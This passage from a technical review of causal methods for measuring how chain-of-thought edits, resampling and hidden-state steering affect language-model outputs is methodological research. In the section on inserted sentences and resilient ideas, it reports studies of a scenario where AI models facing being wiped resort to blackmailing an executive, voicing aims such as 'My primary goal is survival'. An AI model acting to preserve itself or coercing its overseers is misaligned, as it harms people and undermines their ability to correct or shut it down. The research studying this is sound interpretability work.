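| *pending* | *It has already left* | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| *shipped* | *It is still in the warehouse* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| *shipped* | *It has already left* | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the original run, the status was *pending* and the model wrote the warehouse sentence. If the researcher changes the status to *shipped* but keeps that sentence, the chance of a denial rises from 0.02 to 0.30, a direct effect of 28 points. If the model instead writes the sentence anew under each status, the chance is $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.039$ with *pending* and $0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.912$ with *shipped*, so the total effect is 87 points.

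### A sum over everything the model might write

The same calculation works for text of any length. Let $c$ be the text before the edit, $s'$ the new step, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ the later steps and $a$ the answer. Then

$$P(a \mid do(s')) = \sum_{z} P(a \mid c, s', z) \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(z_k \mid c, s', z_{<k})$$

The sum covers every possible continuation and weights each by its probability after the edit. A fixed-text test evaluates $P(a \mid c, s', z)$ only for the original continuation, which the edit may have made very unlikely.

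The epidemiologist James Robins introduced this sum in 1986 as the g-formula, for exposures that continue over time. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains a very similar expression for language models, an integral over all possible chains of thought.

The formula is hard to use in medicine because doctors adjust later treatment to the patient's condition. An analyst has to estimate how they do this and assume that the records include everything that affects both the later treatment and the outcome. Neither step is necessary with a language model, because its sampler draws every later token from a distribution that depends only on the text so far, and the sampler's randomness is independent of the edit. Each sampled continuation, or rollout, is therefore a draw from the product in the formula, and the share of rollouts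 that end in $a$ is an unbiased estimate of the sum. The text before the edit is identical in both arms, so nothing confounds the comparison.

This holds only if both arms use the same sampling settings and the model starts from the text alone, since cached states can differ even when the text is identical. If a different model writes the continuations, the result applies to that model.

Comparing finished chains does not measure this effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. Chains containing the sentence *Therefore, the answer is no* ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

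Rollouts remove confounding but add sampling noise. With 100 rollouts per arm and an accuracy near 50% in both, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore extends 14 points either way. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, a researcher would need 5,000 rollouts per arm, or some way to reuse the same sampling noise in both.

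### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used rollouts to find out which sentences of a chain matter most. For each sentence $S_i$, the procedure is:

1. Cut the chain just before $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence $T_i$.
2. Cut the chain just after $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times.
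3. From the rollouts in step 1, discard those in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the final answers in the two remaining sets.

To compare meanings, a small embedding model converted each sentence into a vector. A replacement counted as different if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences in the data.

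The filter in step 3 matters because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose that only 5 of 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original, and that those 5 lower the accuracy by 40 points. Over all 100 rollouts, the drop is 2 points. The filter recovers the 40-point drop but leaves only 5 rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten are unreliable. The filter does not introduce confounding, because it depends only on $T_i$, which the model drew from the same preceding text every time. The result averages the g-formula over the sentences with a different meaning that the model might have written instead.

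The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers:

$$D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of answers without the sentence and $q$ is the distribution with it. If 60% of rollouts give the right answer without the sentence and 90% do with it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the divergence is 0.31. The divergence is also positive when a sentence makes the right answer less likely, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect. Sampling noise can also make the estimate positive when the sentence has no effect. In that case, with two equally likely answers, the expected estimate is about 0.01 with 100 rollouts per arm, and about 0.055 if the filter leaves only 10 rollouts in one arm.

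Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten competition math problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain of thought with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

They first tried an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Calculations were the most important kind of sentence by that measure, but resampling ranked plans and expressions of doubt highest, such as a decision to go back and reconsider. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that point, but if a plan had already made the calculation inevitable, the change should be attributed to the plan. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

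In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer does not show this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

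### What it costs to measure a whole chain

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. Each sentence needs only one set of 100 rollouts, because the rollouts that keep one sentence also replace the next. But a chain of 144 sentences still needs 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens if each rollout is half the average chain length of 4,208 tokens.

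Most of the effects may still be too small to detect. Each sentence the model writes can change the chance of a right answer, but the average change over all the sentences it might write next is zero. In chains that start at 50% and end either right or wrong, the squared changes must therefore add up to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on average. Over 144 sentences, the typical change is then $\sqrt{0.25/144}$, or about 4 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 7. This estimate applies to replacements before filtering. Replacements that differ in meaning have larger effects but leave fewer rollouts. Sentence 13 stands out clearly, but a ranking of ordinary sentences would be mostly noise.

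In the hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 500 chains for each version of a resume. They resampled only once from each sentence and averaged the effects over clusters of similar sentences, which let them estimate effects of a few percentage points. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 4.9 points for one resume, while the remark that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points for another. But this averaging only gives the average effect of a kind of sentence, so it can't identify the turning point of a particular chain.

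### Do the later steps actually change?

Regenerating later text after an edit is useful only if that text responds to the edit. Bogdan and colleagues checked whether it does by counting how often a later sentence, or a close paraphrase of it, appeared when the model kept an earlier sentence and when it replaced that sentence. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence *Starting with the 4's* 39 percentage points more likely. A remark that the result seemed quite large made a decision to go through every step again 32 points more likely. A sentence that added up the 4s made a later check of the hundreds place 22 points less likely. Some of the other effects they list are as small as 6 points, which noise could easily produce.

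Arithmetic allows a stricter test because researchers can calculate what the later steps should become. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit numbers digit by digit. They changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In $8493 \times 7$, multiplying the units gives 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result given the changed carry.

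The edit failed more often in multiplication than in a second task, finding the best path through a grid of numbers. The most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. In $7967 \times 1000$, it used an altered carry for the next digit but then copied 7967 into the result, as if it had not done the digit-by-digit working. An intermediate value can therefore affect the next step without affecting the answer.

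Activation edits can also change the words that follow. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models the first line of a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, they suppressed the internal features for its rhyme and amplified those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while their ordinary rhyming accuracy was about 60%. The earlier words in the second line also changed.

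However, those words did not seem to make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while they steered it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so a change in the later words is weak evidence that the model chose them to fit the edit.

Changing the model's state at one token sometimes has little effect on the later text. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. They replaced the state at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original one in more than 70%. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so the models could presumably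 still work out the original continuation from it.

### Scoring steps as necessary or unnecessary

Yu and colleagues use regenerated text to shorten chains. They start with a chain that reached the right answer, replace one step with an alternative and have a model write the rest $k$ times. The step's score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j$$

where $V_j$ is another model's rating of continuation $j$, which covers its logic as well as its answer. A high score means that the chain tends to fail without the original step. Steps below a threshold are dropped. On grade-school word problems, this cut the chains of Qwen-2.5-72B from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, applied the same method to ten questions and found an average score of 0.41 before pruning and 0.88 afterward.

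The score is not quite a total effect, because it counts the original chain as certain to succeed since it did succeed, whereas the edited chain has to succeed again. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of rollouts from some point onward, with or without a certain step. The step has no effect, but it scores 0.4. Correcting for this requires regenerating the text after the original step too, as Bogdan and colleagues do. Some of the necessity that Chen and colleagues measured may reflect how hard the questions were.

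### The same edits with the later text fixed

Once a chain is finished, the model can often answer without most of its steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five reasoning models and two sets of math problems. They took the shortest opening part of each chain that was enough for a right answer, then deleted as many of its steps as they could while the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. They did not reword the remaining steps. Their best method kept 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems.

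This doesn't contradict the multiplication experiment. The carry determines which digits the model writes next, but once those digits are in the text, the model can read them and no longer needs the carry. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) extends this idea, hypothesizing that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows whatever answer the chain states. The same model may well have relied on the earlier steps while writing them.

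Some of Nikankin and colleagues' figures fit that hypothesis. Before they looked for removable steps, they deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. After these deletions, only about a third of the correct chains from three of the models were still enough to produce the right answer on the larger set of problems. The share was 43% for a fourth model and 68% for the fifth.

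The choice of test also affects which steps look important. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) masked one piece of a chain at a time, kept the rest and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. Chained calculations were 11 times as common among the most critical pieces as among the least important ones, while setup such as *let x denote* was less than half as common among the most critical pieces. They used smaller models and easier problems than Bogdan and colleagues, but Bogdan's team found the same reversal within one model. Hiding a plan does little harm once the model has carried it out, and a model that loses a calculation before writing anything further can usually redo it.

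Bogdan and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the same chains. They blocked all attention to one sentence, kept the later text fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. For sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less text in between that could change, the correlation was 0.34.

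A small fixed-text effect can also mean that the model can reach its answer without the chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing the entire chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a wrong chain changed more answers, and on a task about anachronisms it changed over half of every model's answers. Deleting text and replacing it with false text can therefore have different effects, even when the rest of the prompt is the same.

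### Sentences the model would not have written

The g-formula works for any replacement sentence, including one the model would never have produced. But we may learn little about the model's own reasoning from the effect of such a sentence. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models often resort to blackmail in this scenario.

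Researchers inserted sentences that might discourage a model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers sampled possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and used those with the intended meaning. The effects of the inserted sentences clustered near zero, while the sampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The model's next text continued as if the new sentence weren't there 24% to 28% of the time after an inserted sentence, compared with 11% after a sampled one.

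Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of a chain. Plausibility may not be the only reason for the difference, because sentences sampled in context also tend to be more specific. For example, after a remark about one way to stop the wipe, the sampled and handwritten sentences expressed doubt about different things. The sampled sentence was *However, that's speculative*, and the handwritten one was *Actually, I'm not sure about this*.

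The pattern also didn't hold in mathematics, where the model ignored a sampled sentence 32% of the time and a handwritten one 9% of the time. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Models can sometimes tell that a step in their reasoning doesn't belong. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested this by telling models that someone had altered one step and asking them to find it. The models located an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. An edit that a model can't locate may still affect how it continues, but if an insertion is conspicuous, the model may also react to its oddity rather than its content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a language model to write a plausible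 but wrong next step in the style of the earlier ones, which is one way to reduce that risk.

### Ideas that come back

When the model regenerates the text after an edit, it may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later, a problem that doesn't arise with fixed text. The edit then seems to have no effect, even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues measure an idea's persistence with a score they call resilience. They delete the sentence expressing the idea, let the model continue, and then look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from that sentence onward and search again. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

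They also define a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++, which uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\big\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the outcome without the sentence and $A$ the outcome with it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

They applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, using four reasoning models, 20 chains per model and 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as *My primary goal is survival*, disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003, and inserting such statements also had almost no effect. Plans were harder to remove and had more influence. The ordinary measure gave all kinds of sentences roughly equal importance.

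The stricter measure, Counterfactual++, is subject to selection bias. The ordinary filter uses only the replacement sentence, but Counterfactual++ also uses everything the model wrote afterward, and that text can be related to the outcome for other reasons. Suppose an idea has no effect on blackmail, which occurs in half of all rollouts. After the idea is removed, it returns in 80% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and 20% of the others, because a model that is heading toward blackmail tends to mention the idea. Counterfactual++ drops the rollouts where the idea returns, so out of 100 it keeps 10 that end in blackmail and 40 that don't. Removing the idea then appears to lower the blackmail rate from 50% to 20%, even though it has no effect.

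This bias is especially likely to affect the results for planning sentences. One such sentence in the study proposes an email threatening to expose the executive's affair. A rollout with no sentence like this is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of how much the original sentence affects the outcome. The result for self-preservation statements is more reliable because they rarely reappear, so the filter discards fewer rollouts.

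A researcher could avoid the bias by blocking the idea one sentence at a time. Whenever the model writes the idea again, the researcher redraws only that sentence, keeps the text before it and lets the model continue. In the g-formula, this replaces each factor $P(z_k \mid c, s', z_{<k})$ with the same probability restricted to sentences that don't express the idea. The resilience procedure is close to this because it resamples from the place where the idea returned, but the counterfactual++ formula conditions on the whole continuation. The method of Yu and colleagues may also be biased, because it requires the entire new continuation to differ in meaning from the original.

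All of these filters depend on the similarity threshold the researcher sets. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. both use the median in their own data, so what counts as a different meaning can change with the dataset. A higher threshold lets near-paraphrases count as different, which weakens the measured effect. A lower one leaves fewer and stranger replacements, and in counterfactual++ it discards more rollouts because more sentences count as a return of the idea. Embeddings can also miss important differences. *The answer is 19 bits* and *The answer is 20 bits* would probably receive a high similarity even though they give different answers. The embeddings in these filters represent each sentence without the preceding text, and Nikankin et al. found that classifiers were 10% to 20% less accurate at recognizing important steps without that text.

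Choosing which chains to study can also introduce selection bias before any resampling. Macar and colleagues studied chains that had ended in blackmail. Along such a chain, the probability of blackmail has to rise from its starting value to 100%, so the sentences raise it on average, even though the changes average out to zero over all the chains a model might write. Each sentence's estimate is still valid, but the sentences are not a representative sample. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), which studies whether models lose right answers by thinking for too long, avoids this problem by selecting points without looking at how their chains ended. The researchers took 379 points at which a small model already had the right answer and continued four times from each. The model kept the right answer in all four continuations at 348 points and lost it in two or more at only 13.

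## Is a change carried forward by the words or by the hidden states?

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to one token's hidden state, has the model generate a paragraph, and finds that the paragraph ends differently. The edit could have changed the ending in two ways. It may have changed earlier words in the paragraph, which the model then processed like any other text (the text route). It may also have altered keys and values in the cache, which would have affected the ending even if every earlier word had stayed the same (the hidden-state route). Sampling rollouts under the edit, as in the previous section, measures the combined effect of both routes.

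### The cache-swap test

To separate the routes, the researcher pairs one text with two caches:

1. Let the model write under the edit, and save the words and the cache.
2. Turn the edit off and measure the outcome, such as the model's next choice, from the saved cache.
3. Feed the same words to the model again from the beginning, without the edit, to build a second cache.
4. Measure the same outcome from the second cache.

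The words are the same in steps 2 and 4, so any difference in outcome comes from the cached states. The effect of the text route is the outcome in step 4 minus the outcome of a run without the edit. This route also passes through hidden states, because a model has to compute them to process the words, but it computes those states from the words alone.

Let $Y(w, s)$ be the outcome when the model has the words $w$ in its context and processed them with the edit ($s = 1$) or without it ($s = 0$). If $w_1$ are the words it writes under the edit and $w_0$ the words it writes otherwise, then

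$$\text{text route} = Y(w_1, 0) - Y(w_0, 0)$$

$$\text{hidden-state route} = Y(w_1, 1) - Y(w_1, 0)$$

These add up to the total effect. One could also measure the hidden-state route with the original words, as $Y(w_0, 1) - Y(w_0, 0)$. The two versions differ by the interaction between words and states.

The difference can be large. In the invented order example from the previous section, suppose the researcher leaves the word *pending* in place but overwrites its hidden states, in every layer, with those of *shipped*. Later tokens then receive the same information as they would after *shipped*, so the chance of a denial rises from 3.9% to 91.2%. If the model writes its next sentence with the edit and then processes that sentence again without it, the chance is $0.10 \times 0.02 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.362$. The text route therefore accounts for 32 points of the rise and the hidden-state route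 for 55. If the model instead writes the sentence without the edit and then processes it again with the edit, the chance is $0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.334$, and the hidden-state route accounts for only about 30 points. The interaction between the routes explains the difference of about 25 points between the two hidden-state estimates.

### Choosing between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser used this test to study whether models act on internal states that resemble good or bad feelings. They built a steering vector from the difference between a model's average hidden states on passages about positive states, such as relief, and on passages about negative ones, such as dread. In each session, the model visited each of two zones six times and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The zones had arbitrary names like *Zone K7* and *Zone M2*. They added the vector at the middle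 layer during visits to one zone, S, but not the other, U. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

The outcome was the choice margin, computed from the probabilities of the two names under a cache $c$:

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

For a steering strength $d$, which is negative when the vector points toward bad states, the two routes are

$$\text{text route} = m(c_{\text{uns}}(d))$$

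$$\text{hidden-state route} = m(c_{\text{orig}}(d)) - m(c_{\text{uns}}(d))$$

where $c_{\text{orig}}$ is the cache left over from the steered session and $c_{\text{uns}}$ is the one rebuilt from the same words without steering. The text route needs no baseline because Berg and Kaiser chose the steered zone at random, so the average margin without steering is zero.

OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, described heavy silence and flickering lights under negative steering, and birdsong and a brook under positive steering. In 300 sessions, the words written under steering were enough to shift the choice in the expected direction, and the cache left over from steering shifted it further. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller hidden-state effects, centered near zero.

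The cache might still matter only because it matches the mood of the text. To test this, Berg and Kaiser ran a second experiment, with 160 sessions, in which the model wrote everything without steering. They then processed this text with steering during the visits to S and compared the model's choice with its choice under an unsteered cache. The hidden-state effect was about as large as before. The two estimates differed detectably in only three models, by 11% to 16% of the effect. By the formulas above, this difference is the interaction, so the words and hidden states had almost independent effects here, unlike in the order example. The hidden-state effect appeared in five of the seven models with unsteered text and in four with steered text.

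Further tests make it less likely that the effect is a general reaction to disturbance. Negative steering of the cache could reverse a preference even when the text about the zone was more positive. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect changed sign in every model that had shown it. The effect also remained when the model's replies were empty, so it didn't require words about the zones. Berg and Kaiser then gave the same steered transcripts to OLMo-2-32B checkpoints from four successive training stages. The effects carried by the words and by the hidden states were both weak in the base model, and came close to full strength only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

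### Two answers with the same first digit

The zone experiment steered hundreds of tokens. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced a change at one position. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they raised the activation of a single neuron at the last position before the answer, it answered 15. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so both runs wrote *1* first. The edit was over by the time the model processed that *1*, so only the cache could have carried its effect to the second digit.

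The neuron is in layer 29 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 35, so the edit could change cache entries only in layers 30 to 35 and only at the edited position. Huang and Liu exchanged these entries between the runs, putting edited entries into the unedited run (a transfer) and unedited entries into the edited run (a rescue). Exchanging all the affected entries reproduced the other run's result exactly, as it must, because nothing else differed. Replacing a run's entries with its own copies changed nothing, which confirms that the exchange itself does not affect the result.

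They then exchanged two layers at a time. Layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect:

| Run | Log-odds of *7* over *5* | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Unedited, with edited entries in layers 32 and 33 (transfer) | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited, with unedited entries in layers 32 and 33 (rescue) | +0.257 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |

Each exchange moved the log-odds by about 68% of the difference between the two runs, but only the rescue changed the answer. The edited run was so close to a tie that undoing about 7% of the edit's effect was enough to bring back 17, whereas changing the unedited run's answer to 15 required about 93% of that effect. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that these layers were enough for a rescue but irrelevant in a transfer.

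Exchanging only the values accounted for about 54% of the difference, and exchanging only the keys for about 14%. The edit therefore mostly changed the information the next token received from that position, rather than how strongly it attended to that position. Berg and Kaiser made the same split for their steering vector and found no consistent pattern across models, so the result may not generalize.

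Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. Before the edit, the prompt was unusually close to a tie, with log-odds of 0.39 for 17 over 15, compared with a median of 19.8 across 18 similar prompts. On another prompt, a slightly stronger edit lowered the log-odds of *7* over *5* from 10.93 to 10.57, nearly as large a shift as on the first prompt, but the answer stayed 17. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how the change was carried forward but doesn't show how often such an edit would change an answer.

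The size of an effect through the cache also depends on how later layers process it. Huang and Liu changed the output of one attention head in layer 33, then the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads together. Each change contributed about 0.02 directly to the log-odds, but the final shift was 0.153 for the single head and 0.034 for the other 31. When they froze the MLPs in the last two layers, the gap between the shifts fell from 0.119 to 0.0025. The later MLPs had therefore amplified one of two equally strong signals from the cache much more than the other.

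### A number held back for the next digit

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found a much larger effect of this kind in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that takes text and images as input. They gave it addition and subtraction problems with results below 100. At the last prompt token, after layer 43 of 48, they found 22 directions in the hidden state that control the answer. Nine of these are closely tied to which digit the model chooses next. The other 13 encode the whole number, but the output layer can't read them and they barely affect the next digit.

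To find out what the 13 directions do, they used pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The protocol was:

1. Run a prompt with some other answer, such as 31, and edit its last token. Set the nine directions to their values for 52 and the other 13 to their values for 57.
2. Keep the cache that results from this edit.
3. Supply the first digit, *5*, and make no further edits.
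4. Read the probabilities of the second digit.

The control set all 22 directions to their values for 52. Across 1,536 sets of prompts, the model then gave the second digit of the first number (the *2* of 52) an average probability of 0.824 and the second digit of the second number (the *7* of 57) 0.010. When the 13 directions came from the second number instead, these probabilities were 0.040 and 0.737, and the second number's digit was the model's top prediction 77.6% of the time. When those 13 directions came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, the second number's digit got only 0.020. The edit barely changed the probability of the first digit, which was about 0.96 with and without it.

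Juan and colleagues also followed the change through the layers at the next position. At layer 44, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the difference that a real change of answer would produce, but at layer 45 the similarity was 0.72. The model had apparently stored the whole number at the end of the prompt and turned it into the second digit only when it had to predict that digit. Looking only at the next token would have shown almost no effect of the 13 directions.

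### What a shared next word controls for

Both number experiments gave the model the same next digit in the runs they compared, so a difference in the second digit has to come from the cache, not the text. The model predicts the second digit at the supplied digit's position, which comes right after the edited position, so the effect can only come from the cache at the edited position. Over a longer shared text, the edit could also travel through the states of the words in between.

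The method can't measure how large the effect through the text would have been. If an edit makes a model write *no* where it would have written *yes*, supplying *yes* in both runs removes what may be the main effect. As with any fixed text, the supplied word should also be one the model would plausibly write in both runs. The digits met this condition, but a forced *yes* might not.

Instead of supplying the word to both runs, a researcher could keep only the cases where both runs produced it. For a single prompt, the two methods give the same result, because the model's states depend only on the text and the edit, whether the model wrote the word or the researcher supplied it. Across many prompts, the second method keeps only those where the edit didn't change the word, and the edit may work differently in the others.

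Copying a cache from another run can also carry over that run's words. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to play a terse nurse and overwrote its cache at each step with one from a separate run in which it played an anxious coding student. The model began to talk like the student. But the copied entries included the keys and values of everything it had written as the student, so it was partly attending to those words even though they weren't in the nurse run's text.

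Sun and colleagues therefore added a control in which the model processed the same text under both character descriptions. At each token, they replaced the nurse's cache entries with the student's entries for that token. The hidden state at layer 28 still shifted toward the student, and the shift depended on which layers they replaced in much the same way as before. Imported words can't fully explain the shift in the hidden state, but the control didn't show whether they fully explain the change in the model's speech. The shared text was written under the intervention, so the control resembles Berg and Kaiser's first design more than their second. The result comes from one model, one pair of characters and ten samples per condition.

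### Moving one reasoning token's state into another run

Copying a single hidden state can also change everything the model writes next. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested this on grade-school math problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them when it wrote out its reasoning but only 8.7% when told to answer directly. The researchers copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the direct-answer run for the same problem, at the same layer and at the last token of the prompt. The model then continued freely.

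For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer. The researchers searched over many patches for each problem, trying every reasoning token at every second layer, which would allow about 2,400 attempts for a 150-token chain in a 32-layer model. Individual patches succeeded much less often, about 20% of the time in early layers and 30% in middle and late ones. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%), and states at verbs worked more often (41.8%) than those at numbers about to enter a calculation (13.2%).

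A patch does not seem to work by delivering the answer. After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it wrote just a final answer. States from early in the reasoning also needed long continuations to be effective. With long continuations, the best single choice of position and layer in the first quarter solved 71% to 80% of the problems, while no single choice in the later quarters solved more than 24%. If patches delivered the answer, later states would probably work better, because the answer is usually known only near the end.

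Many successful patches may therefore have worked by prompting the model to reason in words that then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so some of the effect didn't require a meaningful state. To measure how much the copied state contributed beyond the words, one could keep the reasoning that a patch produced, process it again without the patch, and compare the answers.

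### Editing the first step of a direct answer

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, set out to trigger reasoning on purpose. They looked for internal features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. They then amplified one to ten of these features at the first step of a direct answer and left all later steps alone. These are the percentages of grade-school math problems that the models solved:

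| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, first step edited | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

With the edit, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 for ordinary direct answers and 234 for step-by-step ones. In one example, the most likely first tokens without the edit were ones such as a dollar sign or *16*. With the edit, the most likely was *Let*, which often begins an explanation. Much of the gain may therefore come through the generated text. Starting the unedited model's answer with *Let* would show how much of the gain that word produces without the altered state.

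He and colleagues also tried the edit at later steps, still editing only one step per answer. When they amplified only the top feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the gain dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared. When they amplified ten features, the gain declined more gradually.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden state is more sensitive at the first step. By the second step, the model may already have written part of a number, and some direct answers end after about three tokens, which leaves nothing for a later edit to change. The researchers also selected the features by their activity at the first step, which favors editing there. A fairer comparison would start every run with the same neutral words and vary only the timing of the edit.

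### One edit or an edit at every token

Most steering methods add the vector at every token the model writes. This differs from a single edit because each new token gets its own edit on top of any effects it inherits from earlier ones. We can't find the effect of one edit by dividing the total effect by the number of edits, since the edits may reinforce or duplicate each other.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared steering only the first few tokens with steering every token. Their method, Prefix Steering, begins at the last prompt token and stops after one token or a few. They tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a math problem either in a box or in plain text. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every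 token, and it usually reduced the models' accuracy less, both on other questions and on the math problems. Responses in the math tasks could run to 4,096 tokens, so an edit at the start could affect the form of an answer given much later.

Steering every token still had a stronger effect on behavior in some cases. The edits being compared also weren't equally strong, because Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration, from four values between 0.01 and 10 times the typical size of a hidden state. They kept the setting with the greatest effect on behavior among those that preserved at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Comparing the best version of each treatment is useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't show the effect of no longer repeating a fixed edit.

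Zhu and Zhu also worked out how much stronger a single edit has to be to replace several weak ones. Suppose that an attention head reads a set of positions $S$, each steered with strength $\lambda$, and that position $i$ has attention weight $a_i$. An edit at position $j$ alone has about the same effect on the head's output if its strength is

$$\beta^* = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

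If five steered positions have a total weight of 0.25 and one of them, position $j$, has a weight of 0.10, a single edit at $j$ must be 2.5 times as strong to match them. The match is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. The formula also holds the original hidden states fixed and covers one head at one moment, so it ignores changes in the words and the buildup of repeated edits.

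### Which tokens to steer

A third option is to steer some tokens throughout the response. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared ways to choose which tokens to steer while keeping their share fixed. One of their methods steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the desired behavior. The other also keeps a running average of recent misalignment and steers more often when that average is high. They tested the methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

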